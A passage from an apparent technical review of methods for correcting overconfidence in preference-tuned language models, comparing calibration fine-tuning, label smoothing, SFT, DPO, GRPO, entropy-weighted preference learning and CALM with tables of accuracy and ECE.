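| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all four models on the familiar benchmarks, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling was better for Vicuna, the two methods were level for Llama, and CFT was clearly better for the other two models. CFT did little harm to chat quality. Scores on two tests in which GPT models judge the replies changed by no more than 1.3 points.

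Other results in the paper are less favourable to CFT. Xiao and colleagues also measured error across every option on the familiar benchmarks, and temperature scaling had lower error than CFT for all four models (0.034 to 0.049, against 0.058 to 0.080). They note that the Llama model's errors on individual letters went in different directions and partly cancelled when combined in one chart.

The temperature baseline also looks weak. In Jin and colleagues' tests, described in the last section, a single temperature brought the ECEs of the same four models about as low as CFT did.

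When Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 groups instead of ten, CFT had the lower ECE in five of the eight cases instead of six. The order reversed for OLMo 2 on ARC-Challenge, where the ECE with temperature scaling fell from 0.116 to 0.027 and the ECE with CFT rose from 0.023 to 0.057. Regrouping the same predictions should rarely change ECE that much, so the temperature or the training run was probably different too. Either way, a difference of one or two points in the table means little.

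### Trading calibration for accuracy

Regularised CFT (RCFT) is meant to raise accuracy as well as improve calibration. It adds the log loss on the question text to the answer loss, so that the model also learns from the question, and sets λ to 1. Accuracy on the familiar benchmarks rose to between 83% and 85% for three of the models and to 60% for Vicuna. The ECEs ranged from 0.047 to 0.099, higher than with CFT but well below those of the untreated models.

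The gain in accuracy probably does not reflect new knowledge. RCFT was 15 to 19 points more accurate than CFT on the familiar benchmarks, but the two were within 1.4 points of each other on ARC-Challenge. Without the calibration loss, Mistral 7B rose from 63% to 91% on the familiar benchmarks. 3,000 questions seem too few to teach a model the answers to so many different ones. An overlap between the training and test questions would explain both why the gain was so large and why it disappeared on ARC-Challenge.

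Xiao and colleagues varied λ to show how the calibration loss affects the result:

| λ | Llama accuracy | Llama ECE | Vicuna accuracy | Vicuna ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.088 | 83.2% | 0.122 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.154 | 73.2% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 0.090 | 60.2% | 0.047 |
| 1.8 | 43.7% | 0.018 | 38.8% | 0.105 |
| Calibration loss only | 24.8% | 0.000 | 22.9% | 0.013 |

They recommend a moderate λ, such as 1, as a compromise. But raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered Llama's accuracy by 6 points and left ECE unchanged. OLMo 2 and Mistral followed the same pattern. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy fell by 23 points. The calibration loss lowered Llama's confidence, since ECE went from 85% of the error rate to 54%, but the extra mistakes kept ECE itself from falling.

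With the calibration loss alone, all four models ended up guessing at random. This loss doesn't favour correct answers, because the target for the top option depends on how often the model is right in that group, whichever letter is correct. In the example above, the target for D is 0.60 even if the answer is B. A model that gives every option 25% would satisfy the loss just as well as one that is right 62% of the time with 62% confidence. If accuracy falls during training, the targets fall and confidence falls with them, which is probably how the models reached 25%.

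The method also has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The targets come from the model's accuracy on its own training questions. Once the model has memorised those questions, its accuracy is close to 100% in nearly every group, so the targets approach 1 and no longer limit its confidence.

### An accuracy threshold that nobody has measured

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT by a threshold. They imagine the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero, and call its accuracy the critical threshold. A model below the threshold is in the "calibratable regime", where perfect calibration costs no accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error is unavoidable. They also prove that for any accuracy a and threshold a*, there is a model whose error across all options is at most

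2 × |a* − a|

With a threshold of 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy has an error of no more than 0.10.

The 60% threshold is an assumption taken from the paper's illustration. Xiao and colleagues did not measure the threshold for any model, and they list finding it as an open problem. They place preference-tuned models below it because CFT improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and RCFT models above it because their ECEs stayed higher. The theory therefore cannot be used to predict which models will be easy to calibrate.

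A deeper problem with the definition is that no model could be above the threshold. Any model with above-chance accuracy can reach a top-answer ECE of zero without changing its answers, by giving each one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so the threshold would be the highest accuracy that any model can reach. A real barrier would have to come from limits on what training can produce, but two of the paper's theorems assume that a model can represent any distribution. The higher ECE of the RCFT models may just be overconfidence that temperature scaling could reduce, but the researchers did not try it.

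### The same loss with heavier training

Jin and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the original CFT paper, later trained the same four models with CFT as a baseline for their own method. On familiar benchmarks, the models' ECEs after CFT were between 0.237 and 0.245. ECE fell only for Mistral, from 0.335. It rose for Llama (from 0.178), OLMo 2 (from 0.112) and Vicuna (from 0.058 to 0.239).

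This version included the calibration loss, but at a thousandth of the weight of the answer loss, so it was again close to plain SFT. The main difference was a learning rate 20 times higher. The models also gained more accuracy, 5 to 12 points instead of 1 to 4. Batch size and other settings differed too, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. But the results fit the account above, in which a model first becomes less sure and then overconfident as it fits the training questions more closely.

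Older experiments had similar results. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) found that calibration error rose with each pass over multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and MMLU. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) found that Llama 7B's log loss on test questions became very large as ordinary fine-tuning continued, a sign of confident mistakes.

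Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trace the problem to questions that the model could already answer. They divided OpenBookQA questions into known and unknown ones by checking whether Llama 3 8B answered them correctly over several attempts, then trained it on six different mixtures. Calibration was worse in mixtures with more known questions. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising, whereas both rose together when it trained only on unknown ones.

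Log loss explains much of this overconfidence. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, so mistakes during training keep the model's confidence down. If the model gets every training question right, the loss is lowest at 100% confidence. The model is then calibrated on the training set but overconfident on the test, which is far harder for it.

Removing known questions is not a reliable cure, however. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

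### Label smoothing

Label smoothing limits the damage from memorising by changing the targets. Instead of 100% for the correct option, the target is slightly lower, and the other options share the difference. In the version that Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, use, a smoothing rate ε mixes the original target with an even split over K options:

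target for the correct option = 1 − ε + ε/K

With four options and ε = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target probability to 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each wrong one. A model that has memorised a question therefore has its lowest loss at 92.5% confidence. But smoothing biases a model that was already calibrated. If its top answer is right 70% of the time, the confidence that minimises the smoothed loss is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.025, or 0.655.

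Huang and colleagues applied label smoothing across the whole vocabulary during SFT on the Tulu 3 instructions. This lowered calibration error on MMLU compared with ordinary SFT and hardly changed accuracy. Smoothing helped the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters much less than the 8-billion version. The researchers argue that small models with large vocabularies are less able to become overconfident in the first place.

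Label smoothing has had mixed results in models that are already overconfident. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on familiar benchmarks, ECE was still 0.101 to 0.190 after label smoothing, far higher than with CFT. Jin and colleagues set the target for the correct letter to the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence. This lowered ECE to about 0.05 for Llama and OLMo 2, but it was still 0.190 for Mistral. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks also fell by 14 to 16 points for every model.

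Wang and colleagues got better results by smoothing only the known questions. They identify these during training by their low log loss, using a cut-off that they update as the model learns. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, trained and tested on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Error rate, ordinary SFT | ECE, ordinary SFT | ECE, known questions smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.152 | 0.112 | 0.025 |
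| ARC-Challenge | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.155 | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.020 |

After ordinary SFT, ECE was at least 89% of the error rate on four of the five benchmarks, so the model's confidence was close to 100%. Selective smoothing cut ECE by more than half in each case without reducing accuracy, but smoothing every question did reduce accuracy. The benefit partly carried over to new subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, ECE on four MMLU subject areas was 0.176 to 0.234 with ordinary SFT and 0.098 to 0.148 with selective smoothing.

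The small WinoGrande set, with only 580 training questions, had the highest ECE in both columns. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also describes it as the benchmark most prone to overconfidence after fine-tuning. But the model was almost equally certain on the small and medium sets, so most of the difference in ECE between them comes from a higher error rate on the small set.

### The same questions with three objectives

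Xie and colleagues separated the effect of the training objective from that of the data by comparing SFT, DPO and GRPO. They trained Qwen3 4B with each method for 1,600 steps, using 5,000 examples for each of seven tasks. On lettered questions, SFT trained the model to imitate the correct letter. DPO used the correct letter as the preferred response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. GRPO sampled eight answers to each question and rewarded correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0.

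An earlier section gave the ECEs for the two lettered benchmarks. These are the averages over all seven tasks, three of which measure confidence by asking the model whether its own answer is correct:

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

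According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the figures only partly support this. ECE fell with both methods, as it did on the lettered benchmarks, while AUROC fell after DPO and barely changed after GRPO.

The GRPO model was still much more overconfident than the SFT model. Xie and colleagues sorted the CommonsenseQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the GRPO model had an average confidence of 1.000 but was right only 54% of the time, while the SFT model had an average confidence of 0.614 and was right 61% of the time.

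All three methods used the same questions and answers, so labelled data alone cannot be enough to correct overconfidence. The objective also has to penalise confident mistakes, as log loss does. GRPO barely penalises them when a model is almost certain. If one letter has a probability of 99.9%, all eight sampled answers will be that letter about 99% of the time. They then earn the same reward, and without a difference in reward the model learns nothing from the question, even if the letter is wrong. Log loss avoids this problem because it uses the correct letter whether or not the model would have chosen it.

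The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence about which objective causes overconfidence. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmarks, so the comparison does not show whether the improvement in calibration extends to other kinds of question.

Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model search for documents on a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a chosen cut-off. Before SFT, it searched on 25% to 31% of questions at any cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the share ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%, so changing the cut-off now changed how often the model searched. With a cut-off of 0.7, it searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from always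 searching.

### Restored knowledge or practice for the test?

Fine-tuning could recover the uncertainty a model had before preference tuning, or just teach the model how hard a particular kind of exam is. Xiao and colleagues write that CFT teaches a model "patterns rather than knowledge", which explains why accuracy hardly changes.

CFT teaches the model more than a single fixed level of confidence. Vicuna was right on 44.8% of the familiar questions and 61.7% of ARC-Challenge, with ECEs of 0.038 and 0.033. Its average confidence was therefore at most 0.486 on the familiar questions and at least 0.584 on ARC-Challenge, so it was more confident on the easier test even though it had not trained on it. But ARC-Challenge is fairly similar to the training data, because it has the same lettered format and OpenBookQA also covers school science.

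Training on written answers transferred less well. Jin and colleagues trained the four models with CFT on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and tested them on trivia. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. Average ECE was 0.085 before training and 0.133 afterwards, or 0.111 with the best setting for each model. With only 300 test questions, all three figures are partly due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

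The best evidence that fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones comes from Xie and colleagues' trivia test without documents. After SFT, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, but the AUROC of the model's judgements of its own answers rose from 0.829 to 0.908, so the improvement did not come from learning more answers. The training data included examples of such judgements, and AUROC also rose to 0.869 with GRPO and 0.851 with DPO, so part of the gain came from practising the task.

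Another method may recover some of the original calibration without labelled questions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averages the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Giving the base model a larger share of the average improves calibration but makes the model worse at following instructions. Some mixtures offer a better compromise than linear interpolation between the two models' scores would give.

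None of these experiments tests whether fine-tuning restores the base model's uncertainty. A direct test would compare the option probabilities of the base, preference-tuned and fine-tuned models on each question. If fine-tuning restores that uncertainty, the fine-tuned model should be unsure about the same questions as the base model, including in subjects outside the training. A low ECE on a familiar exam is not enough to show this, because a model can achieve it by learning how often it tends to be right.

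## Does an entropy term during preference tuning correct the overconfidence?

An entropy term probably reduces overconfidence, but the direct evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Slocum and colleagues gave the entropy part of the KL penalty its own weight. The models they trained this way were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than both a DPO model and the SFT model from which training started. In theory, though, adjusting the temperature after training could have the same effect on one-letter answers, and they did not compare the two methods.

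### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the average of ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) over the model's own responses. The average of −ln π(y) is the model's entropy, H(π). The average of −ln π_ref(y) is called the cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), and it is large when the model writes responses that are unlikely under the reference model. So

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The usual penalty therefore encourages varied responses and discourages responses that the reference model would rarely write, and β weights both effects equally. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) separates them by maximising

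E[r(y)] + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary RLHF objective. Many reinforcement learning algorithms include an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but Slocum and colleagues note that these bonuses tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

The optimum follows by the same method as before. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of

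π(y) × [r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − α ln π(y)]

The sign before β is positive because the cross-entropy already contains a minus sign. Several lines in the appendix by Slocum and colleagues have a minus there, which would make the tuned model avoid whatever the reference model tends to write, but their final formula is correct. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2024) derives the same method with the right signs.

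Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α) ÷ Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. The expression in square brackets then equals α ln π*(y) − α ln π(y) + α ln Z, so the whole objective is

α ln Z − α × KL(π ‖ π*)

The objective is highest when π equals π*. If the rewards reproduce the share p of raters who prefer y, π* is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

### The 80/20 split again

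Suppose 80% of raters prefer y to y′ and β is 0.1. The table gives the optimal probability of y for two reference models, one that gives both responses equal probability and one that favours y′ by 99 to 1.

| α | α/β | Even reference | Reference favours y′ by 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 1 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 71.6% |

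When α = 1 and the reference is even, the model matches the raters exactly. With the lopsided reference it still comes fairly close, whereas a model trained with ordinary RLHF at β = 1 would write the raters' favourite only about 4% of the time. Using separate weights for the spread of the probabilities and the influence of the reference model therefore resolves the earlier conflict, in which one number had to control both.

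The formula also implies that a modest increase in α does little to reduce the model's confidence, since doubling α still leaves it 99.9% certain. But Slocum and colleagues found that response quality declined when α was large, and that SPL worked best somewhere between α = β and α = 1.

### What the loss does to a pair of responses

SPL also has a version that trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. With σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), the loss for a preferred response y and a rejected response y′ is

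−ln σ(α ln(π(y) ÷ π(y′)) − β ln(π_ref(y) ÷ π_ref(y′)))

If α equals β, the two logarithms combine into β times the gap g used earlier, and this becomes the DPO loss.

The two losses differ from the first update. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so in DPO the expression inside σ is zero and every pair gets the same push. In SPL the expression is (α − β) times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, α = 0.2 and log-probabilities that differ by 30, a normal gap for chat replies of different lengths, the push has a strength of 0.0095 if the preferred response is already more likely and 0.19, twenty times as much, if it is less likely. DPO's push would be 0.05 in both cases. SPL therefore begins mostly by closing gaps where the reference model gives the preferred response the lower probability, which makes the distribution flatter.

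This may explain why α has a visible effect even in short training runs, while changes to β hardly mattered in the experiments described earlier. Omura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B models with different ratios of α to β and measured the entropy of the text they wrote:

| α/β | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 (DPO) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.977 | 1.113 | 1.323 | 1.483 | 1.718 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 1.2 increased entropy by 30%.

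However, SPL's loss, like DPO's, has no minimum when each pair has only one label. A larger α only makes the push fade sooner. When the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the push drops to a tenth of its initial strength at a gap of 29 when α is 0.1, and at a gap of 15 when α is 0.2.

### The calibration test

Slocum and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. They trained it with DPO and with SPL for one pass over UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset of chat and reasoning tasks. They used LoRA and set β to 0.1, ten times the value in the recipe they were following, because the higher value gave better results on mathematics problems.

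They then tested the models on MMLU and TruthfulQA. They prompted the models for an answer beginning with a capital letter and rescaled the probabilities of A, B, C and D to sum to one.

The DPO model was significantly worse calibrated than the SFT model. This direct before-and-after comparison on lettered questions adds to the evidence from Tulu 3 that DPO itself adds overconfidence. Increasing α/β lowered ECE, and the SPL models soon became better calibrated than the SFT model. Accuracy stayed about the same as with DPO, and models with ratios slightly above 1 were a little more accurate. Slocum and colleagues present these results as charts, without a table of ECEs.

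The formula can explain why SPL was better calibrated than the SFT model. If every response earned the same reward, SPL's optimum would be π_ref^(β/α), which is the SFT model with its probabilities flattened. SPL thus corrects overconfidence left by SFT as well as overconfidence added by DPO. SFT models are often overconfident, as the Tulu 3 measurements showed. Slocum and colleagues call the SFT model their base model and did not test Mistral 7B before SFT, so it is unknown whether SPL brought calibration back to the level of a true base model.

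The size of the effect is harder to explain, because at α/β = 2 the formula still predicts near-total certainty wherever rewards differ much. It therefore gives no reason to expect calibration to improve quickly as the ratio rises from 1. The models were probably far from the optimum after one pass with LoRA. If so, the improvement more likely came from the early flattening of the reference model's probabilities than from any match with raters' preferences.

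### For a single letter, SPL is temperature scaling

DPO's optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Raising this to the power β/α gives π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α), which is proportional to SPL's optimum. The ideal SPL model is therefore the ideal DPO model with the probability of every complete response raised to the power β/α, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

If the whole response is one letter, this is the same as dividing the letters' logits by T = α/β. For example, if a DPO model's odds of D over A are 81 to 1, applying a temperature of 2 would reduce them to 9 to 1. The ideal SPL model with α/β = 2 would give the same odds.

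The obvious comparison is therefore a DPO model with a fitted temperature. Slocum and colleagues used DPO with raised temperatures as a baseline in their chat and mathematics tests but not in their calibration test, although they acknowledge that ordinary temperature scaling works well for the next token on multiple-choice questions. Earlier results suggest that DPO with a fitted temperature would have been hard to beat. On Tulu 3, a single temperature removed the whole difference in Brier score between the DPO and SFT versions.

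A temperature also takes less compute to tune than α and is easier to adjust. Finding the best α by experiment takes a training run for each value and labelled questions to compare the results, while the same questions could be used to fit T in seconds. T can also be fitted separately for subjects such as medicine and law, but α is fixed once training ends.

SPL raised accuracy slightly, which rescaling a DPO model with a temperature cannot do, so the trained SPL models were not exactly equivalent to a rescaled DPO model. It is unclear whether repeating the experiment would produce a gain again.

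### When text follows the letter

SPL and temperature scaling differ if the model writes an explanation after its letter. SPL flattens the distribution over complete responses, so the probability of a letter also depends on the explanations that could follow it.

Let P(a) be the probability that the DPO model begins with letter a, and q(c | a) the probability that it then continues with text c. In the ideal SPL model with T = α/β, the total probability of all responses that begin with a is proportional to

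P(a)^(1/T) × S(a), where S(a) = Σ q(c | a)^(1/T)

and the sum covers every possible continuation c. The factor P(a)^(1/T) is ordinary temperature scaling. S(a) is 1 if the letter always has the same continuation, and N^(1 − 1/T) if it has N equally likely ones. More generally, the logarithm of S(a) is 1 − 1/T times the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to rare continuations.

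Suppose the DPO model chooses D 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. A temperature of 2 would change these to 67% and 33%. But if D always comes with the same sentence, while C comes with any of 16 equally likely ones, then S is 1 for D and 4 for C, so the ideal SPL model chooses C 67% of the time. Although C is now the more likely letter, D with its sentence is still the most likely complete response, as Slocum and colleagues say it should be, because SPL preserves the ranking of complete responses.

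If the explanations are equally varied for every letter, S(a) cancels, but when they are long, even a small difference in variety matters. If the explanations after A contain 14 more places where two words are equally likely, there are 2^14, or 16,384, times as many of them, and at T = 2 the odds of A are multiplied by 128. This increase has little to do with whether A is correct. The stable accuracy in the calibration test suggests that no effect this large occurred. But because variety can shift the odds, SPL's optimum is not necessarily well calibrated on letters, even if the right temperature would calibrate the DPO model on them.

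### Where SPL has an advantage

The case for SPL is stronger for longer text. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, and after a few hundred steps the text often contains nonsense. SPL trains on complete responses, so it can increase variety without this problem. Slocum and colleagues compared chat replies using nine combinations of variety and quality measures, and SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine.

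On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, they measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 128 attempts was correct:

| Model | Easy problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| DPO, T = 1.1 | 26.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO, T = 1.2 | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 21.9% | 43.1% |

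SPL did much better than a raised temperature at 1.2, but the two were close at 1.1. The test used only 200 problems, divided into three levels of difficulty, so small differences mean little. With min-p sampling added, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on a harder set.

In the left-hand column, even a ratio of 1.1 lowered accuracy on easy problems by ten points when the model had one attempt, which is a drawback for anyone who wants SPL only for calibration. A fitted temperature avoids this loss of accuracy, because a developer can apply it when reading the model's confidence and leave the temperature at 1 when the model generates text.

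### Raters' preferences and the truth

Slocum and colleagues argue that SPL with α = 1 is a proper scoring rule, apart from the influence of the reference model, and so can produce calibrated models. But SPL matches the share of raters who prefer a response, so if 90% of raters share a misconception, the ideal model repeats it 90% of the time. The experiment had no group of human raters whose disagreements could be matched, since UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model.

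Calibration on facts requires the labels to follow correctness. Suppose each training pair contrasts the correct letter with a wrong one. With α = 1 and β = 0, the SPL loss reduces to

−ln(π(y) ÷ (π(y) + π(y′)))

which is log loss on which of the two letters is correct. If y is correct on 70% of the questions that the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when y has 70% of the pair's probability. The argument extends to four options if the rejected letter is a random wrong one, because each letter then wins its comparisons in proportion to its chance of being correct.

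DPO with a small β has a very different optimum on the same pairs. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on pairs of this kind with β = 0.05, which multiplies the log-odds by 20. From an even reference, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would get odds of over 20 million to one. Their DPO model was close to certain of nearly every answer, but it was already very confident before training. Repeating the experiment with α near 1 would test whether an entropy term can make preference training behave like log loss.

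The best value of α is not exactly 1 if the reference model is already informative about the answer. Suppose the model is calibrated and gives y a 70% chance, and the labels also favour y 70% of the time. The optimum combines the two as if they were separate pieces of evidence, so the odds of y are (7/3)^((1+β)/α). These equal the correct odds of 7 to 3 only if α = 1 + β. With β = 0.1, setting α to 1 gives y a probability of 71.7%, a negligible error, while setting α to 0.2 gives 99.1%.

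Outside such a set-up, an entropy term does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so it lowers the model's confidence in good answers as well as bad ones. *CATTO* (2026) describes post-trained models as too confident in their wrong predictions and not confident enough in their right ones. An entropy term would therefore reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence.

Sahoo suggests that an entropy bonus could act as a substitute for calibration, because it discourages extreme probabilities, but does not test this. Sahoo also proposes constraining calibration directly, by keeping ECE within a fixed amount above the reference model's during training. This would target the right quantity, but it requires measuring ECE on factual questions at every checkpoint. As described earlier, a model can also meet an ECE target by becoming less accurate.

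### Entropy without a reference model

Xiao, Li and colleagues asked which penalty would make RLHF reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, so that each response y has a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. They call this preference matching.

Let R(π) be an unknown term added to the reward of a response with probability π. At the optimum, r + R(π) + π × R′(π) must be the same for every response. Preference matching requires r to equal ln π plus a constant, so

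R(π) + π × R′(π) = −ln π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

C₁ adds the same amount to every response, and the average of C₂/π is C₂ times the number of responses, so neither affects the optimum. The remaining term is −ln π, whose average is entropy. Exact matching therefore requires an entropy term with a weight of 1 and no reference model, which is SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.

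In practice, the entropy term alone produced unreadable text. Xiao, Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For OPT 1.3B, perplexity was 2,344 with the entropy term alone, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, at 7.2 compared with 5.5.

They suspect that the cause is the number of possible meaningless responses. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Even if every meaningless sequence scored 100 points below a sensible reply, together they would get nearly 4,000 times as much probability as that reply. SPL avoids this by keeping the cross-entropy term, which makes such sequences extremely unlikely.

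Xiao, Li and colleagues instead apply the pure entropy term only to responses with a probability above a threshold under the reference model, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. With this version, Llama 2 7B's preferences matched the reward model's more closely, with the KL divergence between them falling from 2.23 to 1.57 at the main setting.

Surprisingly, the reported entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79. These figures appear to be averages per token, because an entropy of 1.05 for a whole reply would not fit a perplexity near 5. Average reply length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, so total entropy per reply would have risen from about 113 to 201. The model's replies apparently became more varied because they were longer, while its predictions of each token became more confident. An entropy term on complete responses therefore need not make a model less confident in a single answer letter.

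The researchers did not test calibration on questions with correct answers. They say that preference matching is meant for prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion.

### Other penalties

KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO to several other f-divergences. The loss keeps its form, but a different function of π(y) ÷ π_ref(y) replaces the logarithm of that ratio.

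One alternative is forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the tuned model's. It becomes very large if the tuned model gives almost no probability to responses the reference model often writes, so it discourages the tuned model from dropping minority responses. In the 80/20 example with an even reference and β = 0.1, its optimum gives the majority response a probability of 96.5% instead of 99.9999%. That is much less extreme but still far from 80%. Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that changing the divergence cannot remove the bias, because every such penalty depends on the reference model.

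Models trained with the gentler penalties also learned less from the preferences. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. With the usual KL penalty, accuracy on the preference data was 67.2% and entropy was 12.25. With forward KL, entropy rose to 13.01 but accuracy fell to 54.3%, not far above chance. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between the two, gave an accuracy of 66.8% and an entropy of 12.31.

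They also offer a theorem linking these penalties to calibration. It bounds the difference in ECE between two models by how far apart their probabilities are. For KL divergence, the bound is the average over prompts of

2 × √(2 × KL)

If this held, a tuned model that stayed close to a calibrated one would also have to be nearly calibrated. But the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible ECE, when the divergence is 0.125. Guaranteeing an increase of no more than 0.05 would require a divergence below about 0.0003.

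The bound is also false for ECE as the paper defines it. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two options on every question. It is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Now move one percentage point towards the correct option on every question. The KL divergence is 0.0002, so the theorem allows an ECE of at most 0.04. But every answer with 51% confidence is now right and every answer with 49% is wrong, so ECE is 0.49. The proof wrongly measures the error on each question before averaging, which prevents right and wrong answers with the same confidence from balancing out. The example is artificial, and staying close to a calibrated model may well help calibration in practice, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

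Their experiment fits the intuition better than the theorem does. They measured how well the Pythia model's probabilities predicted which of two chat replies the raters had chosen. Calibration error rose during training, and a larger β limited the rise. This error measures calibration to raters' choices, not to facts.

### The same setting turned the other way

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the SPL calibration test. The closest independent work is by Omura and colleagues, who also started from a Mistral 7B model with SFT on UltraChat and trained it on UltraFeedback, using three random seeds. They measured entropy and confirmed that α controls how varied a model's text is. They tested accuracy on MMLU-Pro but not calibration.

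They also recommend the opposite adjustment for most tasks. With α slightly below β, their models became sharper and did a little better than DPO on all four benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 31.8% to 32.4% on MMLU-Pro with α/β at 0.95, and from 26.4% to 28.8% on GSM8K with α/β at 0.9, although the GSM8K gain was about the size of the variation between seeds. Ratios above 1 helped only when a model had more than 100 attempts at a programming problem.

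Omura and colleagues regard a sharper distribution as a benefit, because developers often lower the temperature anyway when they want accurate answers. A developer who chose α by benchmark accuracy alone might therefore pick a value that makes overconfidence worse. Jin and colleagues instead train a model with an adjustable loss and select the loss's settings to maximise the entropy of the model's predictions.

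## Does raising entropy after preference tuning work better?

Raising entropy after preference tuning sometimes works better. Two groups have fine-tuned finished models with an entropy term and usually lowered their ECE, but the results depend heavily on the term's weight and the training data. The more ambitious method, CALM, from Jin and colleagues, differs from SPL in starting from models that are already preference-tuned. CALM shares most of its authors and all four test models with CFT.

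### How CALM works

CALM gives each token in the vocabulary its own scale d and shift l, instead of using one temperature for all logits, so a logit z becomes d × z + l before softmax. Training has two levels. The lower level changes the model's weights to minimise log loss on training examples, using the adjusted logits. The upper level changes the scales and shifts to maximise the average entropy of predictions on held-out questions, without using their answers.

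Done exactly, this would mean retraining the model after every change to the scales, or computing second derivatives for billions of weights. CALM takes a shortcut. It trains a copy of the model for 20 steps and treats the drop in log loss as an estimate of how far the model is from its optimum. It then computes two gradients, g_E for raising entropy and g_L for closing that gap, and moves in the direction

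g_E + λ × g_L, where λ = max(0.5 − (g_E · g_L) ÷ |g_L|², 0)

If raising entropy also closes the gap fast enough, λ is zero. If the two aims conflict, λ grows until the combined step closes the gap at least half as fast as a step along g_L alone. The step changes the model's weights as well as the scales and shifts, so CALM resembles an ordinary entropy penalty whose strength the algorithm resets at every step.

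### Why entropy alone overshoots

Entropy is highest when all four options have 25%, whatever the right answers are. Take the invented model from the section on temperature, which gives its top option 0.97 on every question and is right 70% of the time. Flattening its probabilities has this effect:

| Top option | Entropy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
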